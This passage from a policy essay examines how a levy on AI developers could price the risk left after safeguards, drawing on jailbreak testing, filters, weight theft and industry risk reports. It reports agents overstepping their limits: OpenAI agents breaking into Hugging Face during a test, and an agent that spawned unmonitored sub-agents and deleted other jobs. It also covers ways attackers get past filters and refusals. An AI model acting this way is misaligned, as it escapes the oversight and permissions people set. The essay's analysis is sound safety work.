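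They also simulate what happens when someone finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model answer almost any forbidden question. Risk then rises gradually, because attackers still need weeks or months to finish. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month stays under it. The residual risk that a levy would tax therefore depends on how fast a developer repairs its safeguards as well as on how strong they are at the start.

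But a slow response is tolerable only when the attack is slow too. Growing a pathogen takes months, whereas someone who already has access to a water company's network might need only one working piece of code and an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open question, and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still the clearest published method for calculating the number a residual levy would need.

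### When safeguards share a weakness

Suppose that refusal training and a filter each stop 80 percent of attacks when tested alone. Together they let through 4 percent of attacks (0.2 × 0.2) only if they fail independently. In the worked case, that 4 percent would leave $8 million of expected harm.

Multiplying is correct only if getting past the refusals makes an attack no more likely to get past the filter. That is doubtful, because both check the same text. An attacker who disguises a request as a chemistry exam or writes it in code may get past both. If every attack that beats the refusals also beats the filter, 20 percent get through and the residual risk is $40 million, five times the first answer. If only half also beat the filter, 10 percent get through and the residual risk is $20 million.

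The calculation always requires the share of attacks getting past the first safeguard that also get past the second. Testing the two safeguards separately cannot measure this share. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their testers attack the refusals and filters together, so that the results reflect any overlap between the attacks that get past each one.

Account bans are the exception. The developer doesn't enforce them during testing, because constant bans would leave the testers little time to look for holes. Instead, it tells each tester when the system would have banned them and adds the time needed to open a new account, which a second team measures by trying to get past the identity checks. Adding up hours is safer than multiplying percentages, but it can also give a wrong estimate. For example, a gang that buys a hundred stolen identities at once loses less time to each ban than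 this method assumes.

Attacks can overlap as well. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and its February *Risk Report* (2026) notes that many of the universal jailbreaks the company has found exploit overlapping weaknesses. The company takes this as good news, since one fix may also block jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet. It also means that an assessor can infer little about e from a count of jailbreaks. Ten jailbreaks could all exploit the same weakness, and fixing it would do far more than fixing nine others that attackers never use.

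### Published numbers and published verdicts

Taxing the risk left after safeguards requires a numerical estimate of that risk, which two research papers from December 2025 aim to provide. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a cyberattack into steps. For each step, estimators see the attackers' success rate without AI and an example of a task that the model can reliably do, then estimate the success rate with the model's help. The estimators, which include language models, must give a minimum, a maximum and a best guess, and must allow for the time people lose fixing the model's mistakes.

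*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such estimates to calculate total expected harm. It links the steps in a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it, and draws many random samples to get a range of outcomes. Human experts and language models both provide estimates through a Delphi process, in which people usually revise their answers after seeing the group's. The paper models AI's effect on the success of attacks separately from its effect on their number, so it doesn't assume a fixed number of attempts as the simple formula does.

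Both papers compare attackers who have AI help with attackers who don't, so they are most useful for estimating raw hazard. An assessor would still need something like the Clymer calculation to estimate residual risk from that.

Developers mostly publish their conclusions about the remaining risk. OpenAI's separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, for example, end in a decision about whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, goes a little further. It states that OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, but it doesn't include the estimates. It does include three tiers of capability in most categories, and a rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable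 level.

The framework counts any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm. These figures are minimums. A tax assessor would need the probability of harm and the average damage, which could be many times larger than the minimums. OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This caution is sensible for deciding on a release but would overstate the average in a tax return.

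Anthropic comes closer to assessing residual risk as a whole, because its Risk Reports cover capabilities and safeguards together for all of the company's models. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February report gives its results in words. It rates the risk as "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI and for known chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and low "with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons.

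Many measurements are available, but none gives the number a tax needs. In one trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent, a ratio of 2.53. The scores measure the quality of a written plan, so a tax office can't conclude that the model multiplies the chance of success by 2.53. Every participant made critical errors, and a plan that is 63 percent right but fails at one essential step produces no weapon. Anthropic finds it hard to estimate from such results how much the model would help someone working on a real project for months.

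A figure for jailbreaks is just as easy to misuse. Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 1 day in 5 to 10, or less. By February it knew of none in more than six months, although jailbreaks found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. The prediction implies a residual of 10 to 20 percent of the raw hazard only if harm is proportional to days of access. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, in which case an occasional day of access would add much less risk than that. If one long session were enough to get a usable plan, an attacker could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available, and the safeguards would remove very little of the risk. Anthropic says it can't be confident which is true, so the same figure is consistent with a very small tax or a very large one.

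Outsiders may also disagree with the risk rating. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined the automated-research section of Anthropic's risk report, along with some unpublished material from the company. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low".

The August 2026 report has a more formal structure. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the report splits the risk from misaligned models into several kinds. It treats each as the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that would get past Anthropic's countermeasures. This is the right form for a tax calculation, but the entries are words such as "high", "low"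 and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied, and the post found no rating at all for one of the factors.

The August report does give figures for novel biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists them as a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group tries to make one, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The report treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall risk and mentions estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. The three ranges would produce both of these overall figures if there were ten such groups.

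If the damage equaled the $16 trillion that COVID-19 is estimated to have cost the United States, odds of 1 in 50 per decade would mean an expected loss of $32 billion a year, and odds of 1 in 20,000 per decade would mean $80 million a year. The higher figure is 400 times the lower. Anthropic thinks such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which would raise both figures.

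This estimate still can't serve as a tax base, because it gives the odds of the catastrophe, and a levy would have to be based on how much Anthropic's models raise those odds. Mowshowitz raises the same difficulty when he suggests that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. He also thinks several inputs are too low, particularly the chance that a weapon escapes by accident.

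The risk ratings also change over time, and a tax based on them would have to account for that. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because of greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Uncertainty can justify a higher estimate of expected harm, since a risk thought to be tiny has more room to turn out larger than smaller. But nobody could say whether the change should double a tax bill or multiply it by ten. Mowshowitz notes that the August report retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low", and a tax office would have to decide whether such a revision meant more tax was owed for the earlier period.

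The remaining risk could still be expressed as a number. Companies publish verdicts rather than numbers because their own policies call for decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. A levy would require an estimate of how much more likely they become, and a law could require developers to file the estimates they already make. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addresses how to get from capability tests to risk for one kind of attack. Anthropic cites that work for the view that AI could materially raise the likelihood of chemical and biological attacks, and adds that the methods are still very uncertain. For now, any honest estimate would have such a wide range that a developer and a tax office could disagree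 about nearly the whole bill.

### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and its announcement describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

The water-plant developer has a similar arrangement for its vetted security firms. The developer's $20 million of residual risk is the sum of the risks from several ways of accessing the model. The table uses invented figures to show one way to calculate that total. In the worked case, an attempt with the model's full help raises expected harm by $5 million, which is 5 percent of $100 million.

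| Way in | Basis of the estimate | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | 40 attempts a year, safeguards leave 7% of the gain | $14m |
| Vetted version | 1 attempt every two years, safeguards leave 80% of the gain | $2m |
| Stolen weights | 1% chance of theft a year, $300m of added harm if it happens | $3m |
| Use inside the developer | 1 attempt every five years, with the model's full help | $1m |
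| Total | | $20m |

A raw levy would charge $200 million for the weights, whichever version people used. A residual levy would charge $14 million for the public version, $2 million for the vetted version, and $4 million that isn't tied to either.

The version with weaker safeguards has the smaller bill because so few of its users want to attack anyone. With ten times as many vetted users, equally trustworthy on average, its bill would rise from $2 million to $20 million. If the developer gave this version to everybody, the 40 groups would keep 80 percent of their gain and do $160 million of harm. The raw charge would be $200 million in all three cases.

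Anthropic's documents show why the number of users matters. Its joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an earlier pair, rates misalignment risk as "very low" but notes that Fable's general availability creates new pathways to harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous work can look so much like ordinary research. This must have turned away many harmless biologists. A tax on residual risk would let a developer weigh their business against the tax it would save by blocking them.

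The group of vetted users can also be large. In February, Anthropic said that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from its biology filters, and that a few hundred other people had them. It also offered unfiltered models on secret government networks to any authorised user, and millions of Americans have the required security clearances. An assessor would need to estimate how many of these people might misuse the model or let someone steal their login. Anthropic has made that a little easier since November 2025 by granting exemptions at large organisations to individuals rather than to the whole organisation.

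### What to count as one taxed unit

The tax could apply to the model, meaning one set of weights, or to each deployment of it. A raw levy has to apply to the model. If the developer in the example owed the full charge on both Fable and Mythos, it would pay $400 million for a raw hazard of $200 million. It could then halve the bill by closing one version and moving its users to the other, which might well have weaker safeguards.

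Residual risk has to be calculated separately for each deployment, because the users and safeguards differ. But the developer should get one tax bill covering all its deployments. The risk of model theft isn't tied to any single deployment, and separate bills would encourage tax avoidance. If small deployments were exempt, for instance, a company could split a service with $20 million of residual risk into 20 services with $1 million each.

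Even one bill per model can count the same danger more than once. Anthropic released three Fable and Mythos pairs in 2026. Suppose a developer kept three similar models on sale, each with a raw hazard of $200 million. The three charges would total $600 million, although the same 40 groups would be choosing among the models and could make only 40 attempts a year in total. It would therefore be fairest to tax the developer's whole range of models together and count each attacker once. Anthropic's Risk Reports already assess the company's activities as a whole.

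The difficulty is harder to remove when several developers sell equally dangerous models. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another company's, so each could truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk. A levy on the risk each model adds might therefore collect almost nothing from an industry that does great harm. Anthropic's reports distinguish the "marginal" risk of its own systems from the "absolute" risk if the whole industry behaved as it does. A tax office would need a measure between the two, such as the total harm from all the companies' models, divided among the companies according to how attackers use their models.

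### Stolen weights

Refusals and filters work only while a model runs on its developer's computers. A thief who copies the weights can remove both. The calculation therefore needs a separate term, the probability of theft multiplied by the harm a stolen copy would do.

The February report separates two cases of model theft. If the thief keeps the copy for private use, a single group gets the model's full help. If the thief strips out the safeguards and makes the model widely available, expected harm rises towards raw hazard. Anthropic thinks the second case is unlikely because the thief would have to do this without the company noticing and shutting it down.

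Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it does not claim this for sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. A tax has to count these attackers, even if a company can reasonably exclude them from its security standard, because they are among the most likely to succeed and may be well able to use what they steal. Mowshowitz reports that the level of protection had not changed by August. Anthropic recommends that the industry use stronger security, roughly the fourth level on a scale from the research institute RAND, for models that could replace scarce experts in designing novel weapons.

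The theft term grows with the model's capability, no matter how good the filters are. Suppose a new model has ten times the raw hazard of the old one, and better filters hold the public version's share at $14 million. A stolen copy would cause $3 billion of harm, so a 1 percent chance of theft adds $30 million a year, more than twice the public version's share. A developer facing a residual levy could then save more by preventing theft than by further improving the public version's filters.

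A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. Developers call this distillation. The August report warns that the copy might have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. An assessor could treat distillation as a partial theft, more likely than a full one but producing a less capable copy. Estimating the probability or the copy's capabilities would take more evidence than the published reports contain.

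### Use inside the developer before release

A model can do harm before customers can use it. Employees might misuse it, and it might damage other people's systems during a test, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that internal tools may be "less restricted than product surfaces".

A safeguard's effect depends on how much of the traffic it covers as well as on how often it works, and one wrong label can disable it for thousands of people. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that conversations with contractors who rate Anthropic's models ran without the filters against biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz puts the number of people at roughly 50,000 and explains that the traffic was labeled as internal use. An assessor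 who had carefully measured the filters' strength would have been wrong about all of this traffic, because the filters were off.

In another incident in the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without monitoring or permission checks, and it deleted a number of other jobs before anyone stopped it. A corrective tax would charge for the chance that unmonitored agents do something similar to somebody else, but not for the deleted jobs, since Anthropic bore that loss itself.

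Some models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports on one that Anthropic was using internally in the summer. It solved 62.8 percent of test problems from the company's own research, while Mythos 5 solved 50.3 percent. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

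If a levy started at release, the developer would owe nothing on Model 2 under either base, and developers would have a new reason to keep their strongest models in-house. A levy on raw capabilities that started when training finished would tax Model 2 as though anyone could use it without safeguards. A levy on residual risk starting then would charge for the risk from theft and internal use, $4 million of the $20 million in the example, and add the rest only if the company released the model.

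Existing rules and proposals would support the earlier date. Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for regulation, follows California's law in counting catastrophic risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". OpenAI's framework uses the same four words, but it applies its risk assessment process to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that the model circumvents oversight. That process would not cover a dishonest employee with an unfiltered model, so an assessor could not simply copy OpenAI's figures into the internal-use term.

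## How far safeguards can be verified

A tax office that charged for residual risk would need evidence for e, the share of harm that a model's safeguards remove. It would have to find out whether each safeguard exists, runs on all the traffic it should cover, and reduces harm.

Coverage, meaning whether safeguards apply to every use of a model, is the easiest thing to overlook when verifying them. Anthropic had filters against biological weapons, but for months its contractors' conversations ran without them. Such gaps may be common inside AI companies. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

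For a tax, coverage has to mean the share of attackers who face the safeguard, which can differ greatly from the share of traffic. Suppose the water-plant model's strong safeguards cover 99 percent of its traffic, and the other 1 percent comes through an old interface that someone forgot to connect to them. (All the water-plant figures here are invented.) If attackers use the old interface no more than anyone else does, the residual risk rises from $20 million to about $22 million a year. If 10 of the 40 groups find it and face no safeguards there, the residual risk rises to $65 million.

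### Safeguards inside the model

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it. An inspector can read the filtering code and check samples of what the developer removed and kept. This safeguard covers every copy of the model, including a stolen one, because all copies lack the same knowledge.

The effect of filtering a model's training data is hard to measure. Ideally a tester would compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, but few developers would pay to train a frontier model twice. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, describes early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while leaving useful ones intact. In October 2026 the institute reported on filtering in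 open-weight models that work with proteins, and found it effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which means that further training might restore what filtering removed.

A finding about data filtering can therefore remain valid for as long as the model exists, provided nobody outside the company can train it further. A serious test of raw capability would include an attempt to train the missing skill back in. Any loss of skill that survives this attempt lowers the raw hazard, H, so the assessor must not count it again in e. If filtering halved the water-plant model's raw hazard to $100 million and the other safeguards removed nine-tenths of that, the residual risk would be $10 million. Counting the filtering twice would wrongly reduce it to $5 million.

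A tester can confirm refusal training in a minute by asking for something forbidden and seeing the model decline, but this proves very little about harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the version in which OpenAI dropped its paired scores for risk before and after safeguards, calls the older plan of rerunning capability tests on the guarded model "totally inadequate". Safeguards usually work against direct requests, but a determined attacker will try other methods. A levy based on the old scores would have given nearly full credit for refusals that anyone with a jailbreak could get past.

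Refusals are trained into a model's weights, so every copy of that version has them. But a developer may keep a "helpful-only" version without them, and an assessor needs to know who can use it. Refusals can also be inconsistent within a forbidden subject. The UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

### Filters, and the attacks that test them

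A filter is a separate program that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks the dangerous ones. A developer can therefore switch it off for one customer or team without changing the model. An assessor can inspect the settings for every route into the model, then send harmless test requests that should trigger the filter. If one gets an answer, the filter isn't working on that route. The assessor can also use logs to check whether the filter stayed on between visits.

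Somebody has to attack filters and refusals to learn how much they reduce harm. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute do this and record how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. For the *Trends Report*, they compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. They broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness, but the newer one took more than seven hours of expert effort and a jailbreak nobody had used before. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

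The institute attributes this progress to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring and faster repair of jailbreaks. However, its testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute also cautions that getting an answer from a model may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

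An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, so making that take forty times as much effort doesn't cut the harm to one-fortieth. Seven hours is a small part of a project that takes months. A novice who needed ten times as long as the expert (an invented figure) would spend 70 hours, or about nine eight-hour days. If he gave up on the project after 30 days, he would still have had 21 days of the model's help, or all 30 if someone had already posted a working jailbreak online. To turn the hours from an attack test into a value for e, an assessor therefore also needs to know how quickly the developer notices and fixes jailbreaks.

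The results also vary a great deal by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's attack team, put the time needed for a jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer with excellent biology filters could deserve a large reduction for one kind of harm and almost none for another. Hacking is the relevant harm for the water-plant model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. These tests used different systems and tasks, so the increase from ten minutes to six hours doesn't measure a trend, but it suggests that strong protection is no longer confined to biology.

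Expert hours may become a poor measure of safeguard strength. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers with a similar tool would need computing time, which gets cheaper, rather than expert hours.

An assessor can't infer the strength of a model's safeguards from its capability. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a test of general ability with how often attacks on them succeeded, ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in attack success. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort and money the developer had put into them, and some companies put their best protections on only some of their systems. This is encouraging for a levy on residual risk, since the levy would change how much effort and money developers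 put into safeguards. It also means an assessor has to test each system separately.

Anthropic has gone a long time without a publicly known universal jailbreak. This is useful evidence that an ordinary user looking for one online would not find it, but much weaker evidence that a skilled team has not found one and kept it secret. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism of relying on how common jailbreaks were in the past.

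Anthropic promises that its filters for known chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". Outside testers could check this by attacking the old and new filters for the same number of hours. Because the promise sets no numerical standard, the test would show whether the new filters were better than the old ones but not how much harm either set prevents. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Achieving this would give a company much better evidence to show an assessor.

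### Customers and what they do

Customer checks decide who may use a less restricted version of a model. Paperwork can show that the checks exist. To test whether they cover every user, an assessor can compare the list of approved customers with the list of accounts using the version, and investigate any account that isn't on the approved list. Testers with false credentials can find out how hard it is to get approved, much as one team does in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

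None of this shows whether the approved customers are honest. If one in 5,000 would misuse the model, an assessor who investigated 500 at random would most likely find no misusers. Even after a thorough inspection, the estimate of misuse by vetted customers would still be largely a guess.

Usage monitoring has a similar problem, because a developer can't count the misuse it fails to catch. An assessor can estimate the catch rate by planting cases. Suppose testers open 50 accounts and behave like attackers, and the developer's staff close 45 of them within a week. The catch rate is 90 percent, but with so few accounts the true rate could plausibly be from 79 to 96 percent. If monitoring were the water-plant model's only safeguard, and only the attackers it missed got any help, the residual risk would be between $9 million and $43 million. Real attackers may also hide better than testers.

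Developers' internal monitoring also needs adversarial testing. The UK AI Security Institute has begun attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, and published some early lessons in July 2026. Incomplete coverage may be the bigger weakness. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, a state it calls "eyes on everything". This is still a plan, so an assessor shouldn't assume that Anthropic already monitors everything its staff and AI agents do.

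### Protection of the weights

Inspectors can check much of weight security on site. The AI Office's Code lists measures they might look for, including a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encryption in storage and in transit, background checks on staff, and a review at least every six months of who has access. The register matters most for making sure every copy is protected, since the weights could be stolen from one forgotten copy on a badly protected machine despite the other measures.

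It is harder to verify that these safeguards prevent theft. In the water-plant example, the chance of theft is 1 percent a year. A developer would need about 300 years without a known theft before its record alone could show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance was no higher than that. So the assessor has to rely on staged break-ins and expert judgement.

A staged break-in is informative only if the attackers are good enough. The Code describes one possible standard, a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. An assessor could hire such a team. If it failed to break in, that would be decent evidence that criminals would fail too, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a password.

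Developers seldom publish security claims specific enough to verify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's security appendix for mostly listing principles, such as "zero trust" and multi-factor authentication, that don't let anyone judge how secure the company is. It calls for statements that competent testers tried a particular attack and failed. A tax office would need the same kind of statement to assess the risk left after safeguards.

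### Why testers need two versions of the model

Suppose testers give the guarded water-plant model 100 hacking tasks, attack its safeguards for a month, and get it to complete six. They can't yet tell whether the safeguards stopped the other 94 or the model wasn't able to do them. To find out, they need to give the same tasks to the model without its safeguards. If that version completes 60, the safeguards prevented nine-tenths of the successes. If it also completes six, the safeguards prevented nothing and the model is just not very good at hacking. That should lower the estimate of its raw hazard but earn no credit for its filters.

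Testing a model both with and without safeguards also shows changes that testing only the guarded version would miss. If a new model completed 90 tasks without safeguards and still only six with them, the risk from public use might be much the same as before, but a stolen copy would be more dangerous.

Testers have to try hard with both versions. The UK AI Security Institute showed in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable AI agents appear to be. If testers gave the unguarded model too little and it completed only 30 tasks, they would underestimate both the raw hazard and the safeguards, which would seem to remove 80 percent of the successes instead of 90. (A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test, which is a problem for any measurement of its tendencies.)

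The Code provides for both versions. Besides the version with the fewest safeguards, developers give evaluation teams access, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings and written reasoning. The teams also get enough computing budget and time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases), and engineering help, partly to remove bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

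The process requires outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through it, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Developers commit to keep giving enough independent evaluators free access after release, both to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days unless publishing them would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason.

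The Code's most useful provision for a levy requires each developer's report to the AI Office to compare the risk with safeguards in place with the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. This is close to comparing residual risk with raw hazard. But the Code lets developers express risk in words such as "moderate", so the comparison need not include any numbers.

### Allowing for safeguards that fail later

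A test shows how well safeguards worked during testing. The Code therefore requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for improvements in capability after the assessment. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size.

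In a tax, part of this margin simply accounts for expected harm. If staff mistakenly leave the water-plant model's strong safeguards off 5 percent of the time, and attackers are no more active then than at other times, the residual risk is $29 million instead of $20 million. Charging for $29 million covers the expected harm without adding anything for caution.

The rest of the margin covers doubt about the test results. If an assessor credited the monitoring in the earlier example with a catch rate of 79 percent, the bottom of the plausible range, the charge would be $43 million, compared with $20 million at the measured rate of 90 percent. The developer could respond by paying for a larger test. If its staff caught 450 of 500 planted accounts, the bottom of the range would rise to 87 percent and the charge would fall to about $26 million. This kind of margin overcharges the average developer,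 but it gives developers a reason to produce better evidence.

Findings also go out of date. The Code requires developers to consider how likely their safeguards are to become more or less effective. They update the report when they have good reason to think their case for release no longer holds, for instance because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. For their most capable models, they generally do so at least every six months. That may be too slow for a tax. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, six months separated a system that took 10 minutes to break from one that took seven hours. Testing also makes its own results obsolete, because the institute tells companies about the weaknesses it finds and they try to fix them. An assessor who didn't test again after a repair would either charge for a weakness that had been fixed or accept a repair that hadn't worked.

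### Who does the checking

All of these checks require the developer's cooperation, and in late 2026 developers still largely decide how much of it to give.

The UK AI Security Institute has perhaps the best public record of breaking safeguards, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten critical gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of statutory powers to get access to models. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

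A levy would further strain this arrangement. A company that shares a model with the institute gets free advice on how to fix it, but might well stop sharing if the same test could add $40 million to its tax bill. A tax office would need either a legal right to test the model or a rule that untested safeguards earn no credit.

Developers' own policies don't fill the gap. Under the July 2026 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to assess the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

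The rules for choosing reviewers are sensible: they must have experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete version of the report and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. The policy promises to answer their questions, but it doesn't promise them access to the model so they can attack it themselves. They can find faults in the reasoning, as METR did with the "very low" rating for automated research, but they would have to take the test results on trust. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

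In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund looked at an earlier version with the same narrow conditions and concluded that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". They accept Anthropic's explanation that there may be no established organisations for this kind of review, but think the company could do more to help create them, for example by committing to work with them. OpenAI has moved further from outside checks. Its 2023 framework promised audits of its scores by qualified third parties, while its replacement provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it.

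In Europe, the AI Office receives much fuller information than the public does. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code because it requires developers to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances. Limited publication would matter less for a levy, since a tax office can work from confidential documents, but it would make the tax office's mistakes harder for researchers to notice.

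The voluntary White House accord, which Gan criticises for its lack of penalties, does provide for safety audits. Auditors who examine a company's internal controls should be good at checking whether safeguards exist and are switched on. But measuring how much harm the safeguards prevent requires people who can break them, and an ordinary audit firm may not employ any.

A separate body might supply the people needed to verify safeguards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea as a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

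### What an assessor could establish

An assessor with full access could usually confirm that safeguards exist and are running. Evidence about harm is weaker, and for customer checks and weight security the assessor would still have to rely partly on judgement.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it exists and covers everything it should | Evidence that it reduces harm | How long the finding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
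| Training-data filtering | Filtering code, samples of removed and kept data | Capability tests, including attempts to train the skill back in | The life of the model, unless outsiders can train it further |
| Refusal training | Test requests, a list of who can use which version | Timed expert attacks, compared with the unguarded version | Until the model changes or someone finds a new jailbreak |
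| Input and output filters | Settings and logs for every route, harmless test requests | Timed expert attacks on filters and refusals together | Coverage until someone changes a setting, strength until a new jailbreak or a repair |
| Customer checks | Approved customers compared with active accounts | Test applications with false credentials, plus a judgement about approved customers | Until the customers or the procedure change |
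| Usage monitoring | Logs, staffing records, the share of traffic that staff or software examine | Planted accounts and the time staff take to close them | A few months, or less if staffing or attackers' habits change |
| Weight security | Register of copies, access lists, site inspections | Staged break-ins, plus a judgement about the chance of theft | Until systems or staff change, with access reviews at least every six months |

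## Whether a model's measured behaviour should lower the bill

A model can do harm that nobody asked for, and some models do so far less often than others. Anthropic's (2025) report on sabotage covers harm that comes mainly from a model's own actions, and treats it separately from misuse. If a developer trains a model that seldom causes such harm, the residual risk is lower, and the developer could fairly ask for a lower tax.

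The expected harm a model causes on its own initiative in a year is

q × m × d

Here q is the model's propensity to act badly when it has the chance, m is the number of chances a year, and d is the average harm each time.

Suppose the vetted security firms let the water-plant model work as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, and use it to inspect plants' control software a million times a year. Occasionally it switches off a pump to finish an inspection, and each shutdown costs the plant $50,000 on average. (These figures are invented, like all the others for this model.) If it does this once in 100,000 inspections, the expected harm is $500,000 a year. If it does it once in 1,000, the expected harm is $50 million a year, well above the $20 million calculated earlier for misuse, theft and use inside the developer.

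A model's record of good behaviour should lower only this part of the bill. Someone who steals a well-behaved model can train it to behave badly, and the model's refusals to help attackers already count in e, the share of harm that safeguards remove.

Raw hazard is awkward to define for harm that comes from a model's own behaviour. The number of attackers limits the harm from misuse, but harm of this kind depends on how often the model misbehaves. A model that switched off a pump at every inspection would do damage at a rate of $50 billion a year, but people would soon stop using it. A levy that ignored differences in propensity would still have to assume some rate of misbehaviour for every model, perhaps that of the worst one on the market.

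### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability q in each test, and the tests are independent. The probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of q at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening, so

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

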